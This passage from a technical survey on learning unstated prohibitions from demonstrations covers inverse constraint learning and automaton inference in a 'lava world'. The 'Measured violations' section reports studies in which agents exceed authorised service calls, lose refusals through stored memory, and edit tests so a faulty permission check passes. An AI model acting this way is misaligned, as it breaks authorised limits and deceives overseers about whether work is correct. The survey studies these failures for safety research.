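Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the proxy contains only the first two, overall utility rises for a while and then falls. Every other pair of attributes leads to the same eventual loss. Early gains from an incomplete objective are therefore weak evidence that it is safe to keep optimising it.

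In the lava world, the mentioned attribute is early charging and the unmentioned one is staying out of lava. The exchange argument applies directly when a shortcut exists. The agent enters the lava because doing so saves four steps, and it would do the same to save two. The theorems are harder to apply. They assume that sacrificing an unmentioned attribute always frees something useful, but on the map with the wall, the robot gains nothing by being willing to touch lava. They also assume that attributes vary continuously, while a prohibition is either broken or intact. The harm also has to be serious enough to matter. If the omitted label were the carpet in the coffee task, minimising the attribute would mean walking on the carpet, which would do no serious harm.

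The same differences affect one of their remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep utility rising by updating the proxy at regular intervals, provided the robot also wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. But crossing lava takes one step, so a person who updates the proxy after seeing the robot cross is too late to prevent it.

### Measured violations

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated running robots that had to stay below a speed limit. The researchers damaged and repaired the robots during training, so the dynamics kept changing. One learner, PPO, received only the task reward, which omitted the speed limit. Three others also received a cost for each step above the limit and had to control that cost.

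On the two-legged robot, PPO's total cost averaged 7,368 per task, against 496 to 831 for the constrained learners. On the four-legged robot it was 9,181, against 801 to 1,010. PPO also earned about a third more reward on the two-legged robot and about a fifth more on the four-legged one. These tasks resemble the map with the shortcut, because running faster earns reward directly.

In a third task, a robot arm had to manipulate objects without tipping a coffee mug, and the contrast was less clear. PPO had a success rate of 89 percent and a mean cost of 112,210, compared with 85 percent and 68,818 for CPO, a constrained learner. The standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its mean, so the difference in cost is not reliable. CPO's violations also spiked when the task changed, even though the definition of safety stayed the same, so training with a constraint did not guarantee that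 the agent would respect it after a change.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies a closer match to the lava problem. It gives a language-model agent office and programming tasks that always have an acceptable solution, but in which some rule-breaking solution earns more than every acceptable one. In one family of tasks, the agent could complete more work by calling an external service more often than its instructions authorised. On the small lava map, the best acceptable solution returns 0.663 and the rule-breaking one returns 0.815.

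Training on task reward alone increased both the real work done and the violations that earned reward. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the agent committed rewarded violations in 97.9 percent of attempts on the service-call task after 128 training updates. Training also produced violations in some tasks where the original model had shown none, so the absence of violations before optimisation was poor evidence about behaviour afterward. Because Shen chose tasks where violations earned reward, the 97.9 percent figure is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary work. However, the instructions in these tasks stated the rule and only the reward omitted it, whereas an agent using an over-general automaton has no stated rule to follow.

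Language-model agents can also lose a safeguard through what they store in memory, without any further training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of software repair tasks, and its refusal rate on a separate set of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. The drop measures the loss of a prohibition, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of storing only successes.

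*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. Its agents completed ten sessions in which a program was correct but its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. They wrote notes on what they had learned, then faced programs with broken safeguards, such as a faulty permission check, where the test was correct and they should have left it alone. In 82 percent of episodes with its notes, compared with 3 percent without memory, the model Sonnet-5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

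The earlier sessions had contained no correct test that the agent needed to preserve, and its notes often reduced them to a general procedure for updating failing tests. When Sonnet-5 instead received the full transcripts of those sessions, which still recorded why each repair had been appropriate, it hid the fault in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. But an older model, Sonnet-4.6, hid the fault in 45 percent of episodes with transcripts, up from 11 percent without memory.

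## Inferring prohibitions from the demonstrator's detours

The trace e⁷c contains no lava, but the demonstrator took eight steps to reach a charger only four steps away. If the demonstrator wanted to charge soon and knew about the short route, something was probably wrong with that route. A state-merging learner cannot make this inference because it uses only the labels of the tiles the demonstrator entered, not the other routes the demonstrator could have taken.

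Inverse constraint learning makes that comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they obey. Besides the demonstrations, the learner normally needs a map or simulator, a reward, and a demonstrator model (an assumption about how well the demonstrator pursues that reward). The reward only has to describe the task. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first part is often easy to write down. For the lava robot, the first part is a penalty for every step until it charges, and the learner has to infer what the robot must not do.

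### Cheaper routes as evidence

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator is safe and optimal. Any trajectory that does the same task but scores better on the demonstrator's objective must then break some constraint, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. Their algorithm samples such better-scoring trajectories, which obey the known physics and have the same start and goal as the demonstration. It divides the space into cells and searches for a value O(z) for each cell z, where 1 means forbidden and 0 means allowed. The values must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each better-scoring trajectory.

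On the small map, let each label be a cell. The detour contains only e and c, so O(e) = O(c) = 0. The short route gives O(e) + O(l) + O(e) + O(c) ≥ 1, so O(l) must be 1. The designer can now add a sink state to the over-general automaton and a transition to it from *Working* on l. The automaton then rejects e l e c and still accepts e⁷c.

The short route crosses three tiles that the detour avoids. If the cells are tiles instead of labels, the inequality requires only that at least one of these three be forbidden. Forbidding any of them keeps the robot off the short route on this map, but only a rule about the label l will protect the robot on another map.

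### The likelihood of a detour

Real demonstrators are not perfectly optimal, so it is useful to have a measure of how strong the evidence is. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain one from the maximum-entropy model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more probable. Let R(ξ) be the total reward of trajectory ξ and C a set of constraints. Then

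P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all trajectories that obey C. The parameter β expresses how closely the demonstrator optimises. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser.

For a set D of N independent demonstrations, all of which obey C, the likelihood is the product

P(D | C) = exp(β ΣR(ξ)) / Z(C)^N.

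The numerator is the same for every such C, so only Z(C) matters. Adding constraints removes terms from that sum. Let m be the probability that a demonstrator under no constraints would have taken one of the trajectories that C forbids. Then Z(C) is 1 − m times the unconstrained sum, and

P(D | C) / P(D | no constraints) = 1 / (1 − m)^N.

A constraint gains support by forbidding what an unconstrained demonstrator would probably have done, but loses all support if it forbids anything a demonstrator actually did. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally probable beforehand, so their best constraint is the one with the highest likelihood.

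Now suppose each step costs 1, β is 1, and the demonstrator on the small map considers only the two direct routes, with no doubling back. Without a lava rule, the probability of the detour is

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018.

If a rule forbids lava, the detour is the only route left, so its probability is 1. One demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1 + e⁴, or about 55.6, and three multiply them by about 172,000. A learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rule would end with odds of about 172 to 1 in favour after three demonstrations. Under the same assumptions, a learner that sees only the traces learns nothing from the second and third copies of e⁷c.

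### Hazards that no attractive route crosses

The factor is large because the route through the lava would have saved four steps. The detour is eight steps long throughout the table, while the length of the route through the lava varies.

| Steps through the lava | Probability of the detour without a lava rule | Factor per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
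| 10 | 0.881 | 1.135 |
| 12 | 0.982 | 1.018 |

When the lava route takes 12 steps, a sensible demonstrator would nearly always avoid it even without a rule, so avoiding it is very weak evidence of one. It would take 222 such demonstrations to provide as much evidence as one from the original map. On the map where a wall replaces the lava, there is no lava route to avoid, so the factor is exactly 1.

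In an experiment by Scobee and Sastry, simulated agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right under several constraints, one of which forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of every type it was looking for but missed this one. Hardly any agent heading right would have moved up and left anyway, so the move's absence from the data was unsurprising.

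Demonstrations can reveal a prohibition only where breaking it would have increased the demonstrator's reward. This limit matters less if the robot stays where the demonstrations took place, because an optimising robot with the same reward would have no reason to enter a hazard that no high-reward route crosses. If the map or the goal changes, the best route may cross a hazard that the demonstrations did not reveal.

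### From greedy search to neural networks

The learner can rank constraints by likelihood, but it must choose from a restricted list. If it may forbid any combination of states and actions, the constraint that forbids everything outside the demonstrations always has the highest likelihood, because it makes Z(C) as small as possible. Scobee and Sastry therefore build their answer from minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature (such as a label).

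Their algorithm computes the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would visit each state, take each action and encounter each feature at least once. It discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates, adds the remaining one that rules out the most probability, then recomputes the probabilities and repeats. Finding the best set of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, but after i rounds this greedy method has ruled out at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would rule out. That fraction is 75 percent for two constraints and never falls below about 63 percent.

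The search stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. On the small map, the search stops after one round because forbidding the label l removes 98.2 percent of the probability and leaves only the detour. However, forbidding either of the empty tiles beside the lava removes just as much, so the algorithm needs another preference to choose the label.

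With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the algorithm matched the behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the algorithm took its reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It found the obstacle but forbade only some of the obstacle's cells, along with three free ones. Once it had forbidden enough of the obstacle to make walking through the rest unlikely, forbidding the remaining cells no longer improved the match.

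The derivation is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended it to uncertain outcomes, such as those caused by wind in the original lava world, with a related model based on causal entropy. The greedy search also must list every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles.

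Anwar and colleagues removed that second restriction by replacing the list with a neural network ζ, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. An agent first learns to maximise the known reward subject to the current ζ. The algorithm then compares the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations and adjusts ζ along the gradient

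average over demonstrations of ∇log ζ(ξ) − average over the agent's trajectories of ∇log ζ(ξ).

Training raises ζ where the demonstrators went and lowers it where only the agent goes. On the small map, the agent would first cross the lava, ζ would fall along that route, and the agent would eventually switch to the detour. The two averages then cancel and training settles. An extra term in the objective pushes ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

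In one test by Anwar and colleagues, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it entered a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on the reward alone moved back and forth on one such tile, while an agent that also had constraints learned from proper laps matched the expert. A more revealing test transferred constraints from a simulated four-legged robot to a different robot and to a copy of the first with two disabled legs. Constraints from two simpler learning methods kept both new robots perfectly safe, but the robots earned less than agents that ignored the constraints and had their episodes cut short for violations. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the simpler methods' constraints forbade too much. Only the constraints from their own method allowed expert-level performance.

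These methods from 2018 to 2021 established the basic approach, and later ones have mostly tried to reduce the data and knowledge it requires. As described here, the earlier methods forbid states, actions or features regardless of what happened before, so they cannot represent the drying rule, which requires memory. However, Chou and colleagues note that their method extends to constraints on whole trajectories.

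### One task and several

The learner tends to forbid too much because the demonstration gives no evidence about some labels. On the small map, it shows that e and c are allowed, and the demonstrator avoids the short route, which indicates that l is forbidden, but nothing shows whether water (w) or drying tiles (d) are allowed. The learner could forbid l alone, l and w, l and d, or all three. Each of these rules gives the detour a probability of 1, so the likelihood cannot distinguish between them. Forbidding all three amounts to forbidding everything not demonstrated, which has the same drawback as rejecting every label that has no transition.

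Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain why training can favour forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit. Many algorithms reward the agent for varied behaviour, so it has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The learner then improves its score by forbidding any state that the agent visits and the demonstrator does not.

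Their remedy is to learn from several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint. In their example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For the lava robot, a second task might put the charger on the far side of a pool, so the demonstrator wades through, dries off and charges. The trace w d c rules out a blanket ban on water or drying tiles, leaving only the ban on lava.

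The algorithm sets up a game between several agents, one per task, and an opposing player. Each agent tries to maximise its own reward under the current constraint. The opposing player chooses the constraint, looking for one that all the demonstrators satisfy but that the agents, taken together, violate as much as possible. Because the constraint must fit the pooled demonstrations from every task, any place that a demonstrator visited in at least one task remains permitted.

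Adding tasks also helps because a varied set is more likely to include one whose best route runs through the hazard. The likelihood factors from independent demonstrations multiply, and a single such task can outweigh hundreds whose best routes avoid the hazard. This benefit depends on all the tasks sharing the constraint. If lava were forbidden on deliveries but acceptable in emergencies, a demonstration of crossing it in an emergency would make lava appear permitted in every task, because the opposing player may choose only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies.

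Kim and colleagues also state when the demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely. The demonstrations must include as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. For each policy, the demonstrator must have been able to earn more without the constraint, and no policy may behave like a mixture of the others. The small map has 12 open tiles and four moves, so even this simple map requires 48 such policies. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong aim for realistic problems.

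They instead guarantee, for a single task, that some constraint found during training leads to an agent that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the demonstrator did, with the excess shrinking towards zero as training continues. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but the true constraint must be among those the learner considers. The guarantee concerns behaviour on the demonstrated task, and two constraints that differ only where the demonstrator never goes can satisfy it equally well.

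### Choosing where to demonstrate

If informative tasks are the ones in which the constraint gets in the way, a learner could ask for them instead of waiting for them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method for continuous spaces that picks the start and goal of each new demonstration.

The method looks for points where a demonstrated path presses against an obstacle, like a string pulled tight around a corner. It uses these points to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint everywhere, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It places a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary at that point. The demonstrator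 supplies the path, and the cycle repeats.

Qiu and colleagues compared actively choosing starts and goals with choosing them at random, and measured how often each method correctly classified sampled points as safe or unsafe. For a simulated vehicle and three obstacle shapes, active choice scored 99.96, 100 and 99.56 percent, against 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 percent for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter, the scores were 99.19 and 94.23 percent. Most of the space is easy to classify, so error rates show the difference more clearly. On the quadcopter task, active choice cut errors from 5.8 to 0.8 percent. On the vehicle tasks, the improvement was mainly near obstacle boundaries.

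In the lava world, the equivalent would be to put the robot on one side of a suspicious tile and the charger on the other, and see whether the demonstrator walks around it. This takes little effort and is safe, because the demonstrator never has to touch the lava. It also shortens the lava route from 12 steps to 4, so avoiding it becomes strong rather than weak evidence of a prohibition. But the learner must already have the tile on its map and a label for it. The simulated demonstrators also optimised a known cost function, so the scores do not show how well the method works with people who wander.

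### Violations made from safe data

The most recent of these methods, Counterfactual KKT, also removes the need for a simulator. Zhang and colleagues designed it for cases where the learner has only safe demonstrations and the reward. They mainly compare it with ICSDICE, which also learns from a fixed data set but needs additional recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint.

The method creates its own unsafe examples in five steps:

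1. It trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. It takes a window of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and adds random noise to the actions, which gives 64 altered versions.
3. It runs the original actions and each altered version through the learned model from the same starting state.
4. It adds up the discounted reward over each run, plus an estimate of what the demonstrator could still earn from the final state.
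5. It keeps the altered runs that score higher than the original, and trains a second network to label them unsafe.

No robot carries out the altered actions. Step 4 includes the estimate because a run could otherwise score well by collecting reward early, even if it ended in a bad state.

The justification is the earlier lemma that any alternative with a higher return than an optimal demonstrator's must break a constraint. Applying it to these short runs also requires an exact model of the dynamics and the exact value of the best permitted continuation from every state. The proof is that if every step of the altered run were permitted, one could follow it and then continue in the best permitted way. This would give a permitted trajectory with a higher return than the demonstrator's, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator's was the best.

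On the small map, an altered run straight through the lava scores higher than the detour, so at least one of the altered run's four steps must be unsafe. As in the method of Chou and colleagues, we cannot tell from this which steps are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues train the network to raise its average danger score along the whole run, so some safe steps are wrongly labeled unsafe.

The labels were fairly good, even though the learned model and the value estimate were only approximate. In five simulated robot tasks, 92 to 100 percent of the retained runs contained a real violation, and 75 to 100 percent of the states in those runs were unsafe. In one task, where a running robot had to stay on one side of a line, no run was in violation after its first step, but 83 percent were by the last step. Shorter windows could miss such delayed effects.

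When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on unsafe examples, it ranked states well by danger but rejected every transition in the test data. This was the familiar "forbid everything" answer, and the resulting agents achieved almost nothing.

The second half of the method corrects it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. At such an optimum, if a small change would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. A driver in a hurry who holds 50 kilometres per hour on an empty road is presumably up against a speed limit of 50. The KKT part of the training fits the constraint to the demonstrations in this way and penalises it for classifying them as unsafe. When this part was used alone, the learned constraint was too permissive in four of the five tasks. In one, it allowed 99 percent of test transitions when only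 77 percent were safe. On average, the two halves together came closer to the true share of safe transitions than either did alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on the four mazes in which planners with ICSDICE maps had cut through obstacles. They measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as their shared area divided by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. A planner using Counterfactual KKT's maps spent between 4.2 and 9.3 percent of its time in violation, compared with 14.0 to 20.9 percent for ICSDICE. Some of the remaining violations come from the robot clipping corners, since a planner with the true map also spent up to 6 percent of its time in violation.

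In the five robot tasks, violations were 34.6 to 96.8 percent lower than with ICSDICE. The smallest drop was from 83.0 to 54.3 unsafe steps per 1,000, and the largest was from 87.5 to 2.8. Return improved in two tasks and fell in the other three. The reductions in violations are large for a constraint learner with less data, but training the final agents took more than safe data. Zhang and colleagues used the learned constraint to filter the same mixed recordings that ICSDICE relies on, and trained the agents on what passed the filter.

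The tasks also suit the method. In two of them, the constraint was a speed limit and the reward increased with speed, so random changes that raised the reward tended to break the limit. In the other three, the link was less direct, but running still tended to push the robot towards the forbidden states. If reward and hazard were unrelated, the procedure would find few unsafe runs with higher reward, for the same reason that a 12-step lava route has so little effect on the likelihood.

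### When the premises fail

All of these inferences attribute an unexplained detour to a prohibition. If the learner has the wrong reward, it will mistake ordinary preferences for rules. Suppose lava is harmless, but the tile just right of the start has a rough floor that the demonstrator dislikes as much as five extra steps. The short route is then equivalent to 9 steps, and the demonstrator takes the detour 73 percent of the time without any rule. Three detours should multiply the odds of a lava rule by about 2.6, but a learner that counts only steps multiplies them by 172,000.

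Zhang and colleagues measured how much their method depends on the reward by replacing it with a learned approximation. With a network trained only to predict reward values, unsafe steps rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per 1,000 for the running robot that had to stay on one side of a line, and from 15.3 to 89.4 for a four-legged robot. Both of the increased rates are higher than the averages for ICSDICE. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well lowered the rates to 51.1 and 67.0, but a learner that lacks the true reward would not have its slope either.

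A suboptimal demonstrator weakens the evidence but may not destroy it. In the likelihood model, a careless demonstrator has a lower β. At β = 0.1 the factor for one detour on the small map is only 2.5, so a learner that assumes β = 1 is far too confident. Chou and colleagues allow for a demonstrator whose cost is at most 1 + δ times the best possible. An eight-step detour then implies that the best permitted route costs at least 8/(1 + δ), which still proves the four-step route unsafe if δ is below 1. If the demonstrator might take twice as long as necessary, the detour no longer proves this.

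Habits cause a different problem by making demonstrations depend on one another. The factor of 172,000 assumes that the demonstrator chose independently each time. If one demonstrator in a hundred always takes the detour, whatever the rules, and the rest follow the model, one detour multiplies the odds of a lava rule by 36, and three by the same person multiply them by 99.9. The factor never exceeds 100, however many times that person repeats the detour, because repetition cannot rule out that they have the habit. Demonstrations from different people, or from tasks where the habit would be very inconvenient, provide more evidence than further repetitions.

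In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) compare the demonstrations with a known reference controller, which pursues the task without regard to safety. They note that if the expert departs from the controller for reasons unrelated to safety, such as habit, the learner adds the avoided states to the forbidden set. Erring toward caution is preferable near lava, but it can block the only route to a charger.

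Even with an ideal learner and ideal data, the learned set of forbidden states may differ from the one the designer intended. Yang and Sibai report a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under certain conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable set, which contains the failure states and every state from which, in the worst case, no action can prevent failure. For example, a car speeding towards a wall one metre away has not yet crashed, but a careful driver is never in that position, so the learner forbids it as well as the crash.

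On the small map, the two sets coincide because the robot can always stop or turn back before the lava. If the tile before the lava were ice, on which the robot could only slide forward, careful demonstrators would avoid the ice too, and the learner would forbid both. Forbidding both is correct for keeping this robot safe, and Yang and Sibai use the larger set to build a filter that overrides dangerous actions. But it misdescribes the task, because ice is harmless to a robot with better grip. An automaton with a transition from ice to the sink state would reject the second robot's safe shortcut across the ice as a violation.

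## Inferring prohibitions that depend on history

A list of forbidden tiles cannot express the rule against charging while wet. A robot whose trace is w d c may charge, but one whose trace is d w c is still wet when it reaches the charger. Both traces contain each of the three labels once, so banning any of these labels would rule out both traces.

If the robot's state included a bit recording whether it was wet, the rule would become a ban on being on a charger tile with the bit on, and a learner of forbidden states could find it. But someone would have to know in advance that wetness was worth recording. Recording the whole history would avoid that choice, but with just five labels there are already 390,625 possible histories of eight steps.

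A learner can instead use whole automata or temporal logic formulas as its hypotheses, so that each candidate has its own memory. The learner then uses a demonstrator model to calculate how probable the recorded behaviour would be if someone were attempting the task the candidate describes.

### Demonstrations compared with random actions

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., NeurIPS 2018) derives a simple model of this kind. A candidate specification φ is a set of traces that count as completing the task. For each candidate, the model needs the probability r that a robot choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy φ, and the probability s that the demonstrator satisfies φ. The learner estimates s as the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy φ.

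Suppose s is the only thing known about the demonstrator. The maximum-entropy distribution over traces then keeps the relative probabilities that random actions would give, both among the traces that satisfy φ and among those that do not. It only rescales the two groups so that the first has total probability s:

P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) × s/r if ξ satisfies φ, and P_random(ξ) × (1 − s)/(1 − r) otherwise.

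For N independent demonstrations, the factors P_random(ξ) are the same whatever the candidate, so they cancel when the learner compares candidates. The rest is

score(φ) = (s/r)^(sN) × ((1 − s)/(1 − r))^((1 − s)N) = exp(N · D(s‖r)),

where D(s‖r) = s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that succeeds with probability s and one with probability r. This score is high whenever s and r are far apart, even if the demonstrator satisfies φ much less often than chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any candidate for which s is below r. They treat the remaining candidates as equally probable beforehand, so the score is proportional to the posterior probability.

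If every demonstration satisfies φ, then s = 1 and the score is (1/r)^N. A specification that random actions rarely satisfy gets a high score, because demonstrations are unlikely to satisfy it every time by accident. If two candidates both accept all the demonstrations and the language of one lies inside the language of the other, random actions cannot satisfy the smaller one more often, so it scores at least as well. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer the stricter automaton when positive traces alone rule out neither. As with Scobee and Sastry's constraints, the learner must choose from a restricted list, because otherwise the set of recorded traces would always score highest.

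The open tiles of the small map form a ring of twelve, which makes r easy to calculate. A random robot steps either way round the ring with equal probability until it charges. It always charges eventually, so r = 1 for "reach the charger". To charge without touching lava, it must get eight tiles from its start in one direction before it gets two tiles in the other, which has probability 2/10. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lava rule by 5, and three detours multiply them by 125.

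However, the model assumes that the demonstrator has no preference among successful traces, even for shorter ones, so it treats avoiding anything a random robot would have hit as evidence of a prohibition. Suppose the lava is instead in the top left corner, two steps up from the start, and the bottom row is clear. A demonstrator in a hurry would take the four-step route along the bottom with or without a lava rule. But a random robot reaches the charger before the lava only one time in three, so each such demonstration triples the odds of a lava rule. A model with a penalty of 1 per step would multiply them by only 1.018. The random-action model can therefore detect a prohibition that no efficient route would have revealed, but if the corner held a harmless carpet, the same demonstrations would be equally strong evidence that the carpet was forbidden.

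### When a demonstration looks like a mistake

Because s can be less than 1, the learner may choose a candidate that some demonstrations violate. This makes it robust to errors, but it can also make it miss an exception to a rule. For example, suppose random actions make the 2,187 lava-free sequences of eight labels counted earlier equally probable. About half satisfy the drying rule, so five demonstrations that all satisfy it give it a score of about 2⁵ = 32. Only 128 avoid water altogether. If one of the five demonstrations gets wet and dries off, "never touch water" still scores about 7,400, because the model can treat that demonstration as a failure. The drying rule scores higher only when at least three of the five demonstrations enter the water.

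Real maps can make a prohibition easier to rule out. If water is so rare that a random robot avoids it in 90 percent of episodes, one demonstration in five that touches water is enough to eliminate "never touch water", because the demonstrator would be avoiding water less often than chance.

A faulty sensor can also make a good demonstration look like a violation. If the recorder mistakes the drying tile for an empty one, w d c becomes w e c. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) groups each recorded trace with others that differ from it in some positions, then searches for the smallest formula that accepts at least one trace in every group. The group around w e c includes w d c, so the drying rule remains possible. In the paper's evaluation, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing learners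 did.

### An experiment that supplied the lava rule

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the random-action posterior by giving the learner five demonstrations in the lava world. A small grammar generated 930 candidate formulas, and the learner combined each with the two requirements already programmed into the robot, to recharge and to avoid lava. Some candidates were plausible and others were odd, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava.

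Computing r is the slowest step, taking 0.4 seconds per candidate on average. To save time, the learner orders the candidates by implication and works from the strictest to the most permissive. It can skip any candidate that accepts no more demonstrations than a stricter one directly before it, because the stricter one scores at least as well. It computed r for only 172 candidates, about 18 percent of the list, and finished in roughly 95 seconds. The formula it chose was exactly the drying rule.

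The result shows that a few successful demonstrations can reveal a rule that depends on history, but it doesn't show that they can reveal the lava rule. The designers also chose the grammar, which happened to contain the right answer.

### Searching without a list

The set of all automata is infinite, so a learner cannot rank them one by one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, which first appeared in 2021 and whose authors revised it in 2023, uses the demonstrations to decide where to look. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give each automaton an energy,

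U = size + θ × surprise,

and search for low values. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, and θ sets its weight relative to size. The probability comes from a planner that receives a reward λ for an episode the automaton accepts and nothing for one it rejects. Like the maximum-entropy demonstrators described earlier, it usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

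The search starts with no labelled examples and repeats five steps:

1. A solver finds the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labelled examples so far. The algorithm picks one at random, favouring smaller ones.
2. The planner calculates how someone attempting that automaton's task would act.
3. At each point where the demonstrations could have gone differently, the algorithm calculates how the surprise would change if the alternatives there were worth more or less.
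4. It picks one of these points and samples a path that leaves the demonstrations there. If the alternatives look too attractive, it takes a path that the automaton accepts and labels it negative. If they look too poor, it takes a path that the automaton rejects and labels it positive.
5. It adds this conjectured example to the others and returns to the first step.

No one has confirmed these labels, and some will be wrong. The algorithm therefore uses simulated annealing, a search method that always accepts an improvement and occasionally accepts a worse result, but does so less often as the search continues. Every ten rounds, it also returns to one of the better sets of examples it has found. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), by contrast, a teacher labels the traces on which candidate formulas disagree.

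On the small map, suppose the current candidate is the over-general automaton and the planner considers only the two direct routes. Both end at the charger, so each has probability 1/2, and the detour has a surprise of ln 2, or about 0.69. The algorithm can label the alternative, e l e c, as negative. An automaton that sends lava to a sink state rejects this string, as the label requires, and with λ = 10 it makes the detour almost certain, so the surprise falls nearly to zero.

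The new automaton is also larger. If size is the number of transitions that change the state, as in one of the paper's examples, the lava transition adds 1 to the energy. With θ = 1, adding the sink state lowers the energy by only 0.69 if there is one detour, which is too little to offset this increase, but by 1.39 if there are two. The search therefore keeps a prohibition only if it explains enough behaviour to offset the added size.

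When two actions have the same effect, the algorithm might label a copy of the demonstration negative just because it used the other action. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

### What two demonstrations revealed

The two experiments used the eight-by-eight lava world with wind. In one demonstration, the robot went directly to a charger. In the other, the wind pushed it into the water, and it detoured to a drying tile before heading for a charger. The second path is surprising if the task is only to charge and avoid lava, because a more direct route was available.

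| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Both, complete | The wet one only, cut short |
| Rules known beforehand | None | Reach a charger; avoid lava |
| Candidates | All automata over four tile colours | Those that enforce the known rules |
| Main result | Drying rule and a sink state | Drying rule |
| Search time | 542 seconds | 353 seconds |

In both experiments, the algorithm had the map, the wind probabilities and a planner that looked 15 steps ahead. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also removed empty tiles from the labelled examples and collapsed repeated colours into one, so that the learner would not try to count steps. Listing automata from the smallest upward took 617 seconds in the first experiment and 820 in the second, and found worse explanations.

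The second experiment needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton, but like the 2018 experiment, it began with the lava rule. The first experiment is more relevant to the missing prohibition. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that the learner needed many conjectured negatives to discover that one tile colour leads to a sink state, and that this discovery produced a large drop in energy after about 15 rounds. Lava is the only colour that breaks the true task from every unfinished state, so the learner had presumably found the lava rule. If so, the algorithm inferred the rule from two unlabelled successes, because the planner predicted that the robot would cross lava more often than it did.

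The learned automata still differed from the true one in what they accepted after certain tiles. On that map and within 15 steps, the differences had little or no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrations could not correct them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude more generally that when a hazard is absent from the workspace, "one cannot hope to learn this aspect of the task". As on the map with the wall, behaviour gives no evidence for the rule, so the learner selects the smaller automaton.

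### Several small automata instead of one

The size penalty depends on how the learner represents the task. In the single lava-world automaton, the rule against lava requires two transitions to *Broken*, one from *Dry* and one from *Wet*. A task with ten stages would require ten such transitions for the same rule, and the search would need enough evidence to justify all of them.

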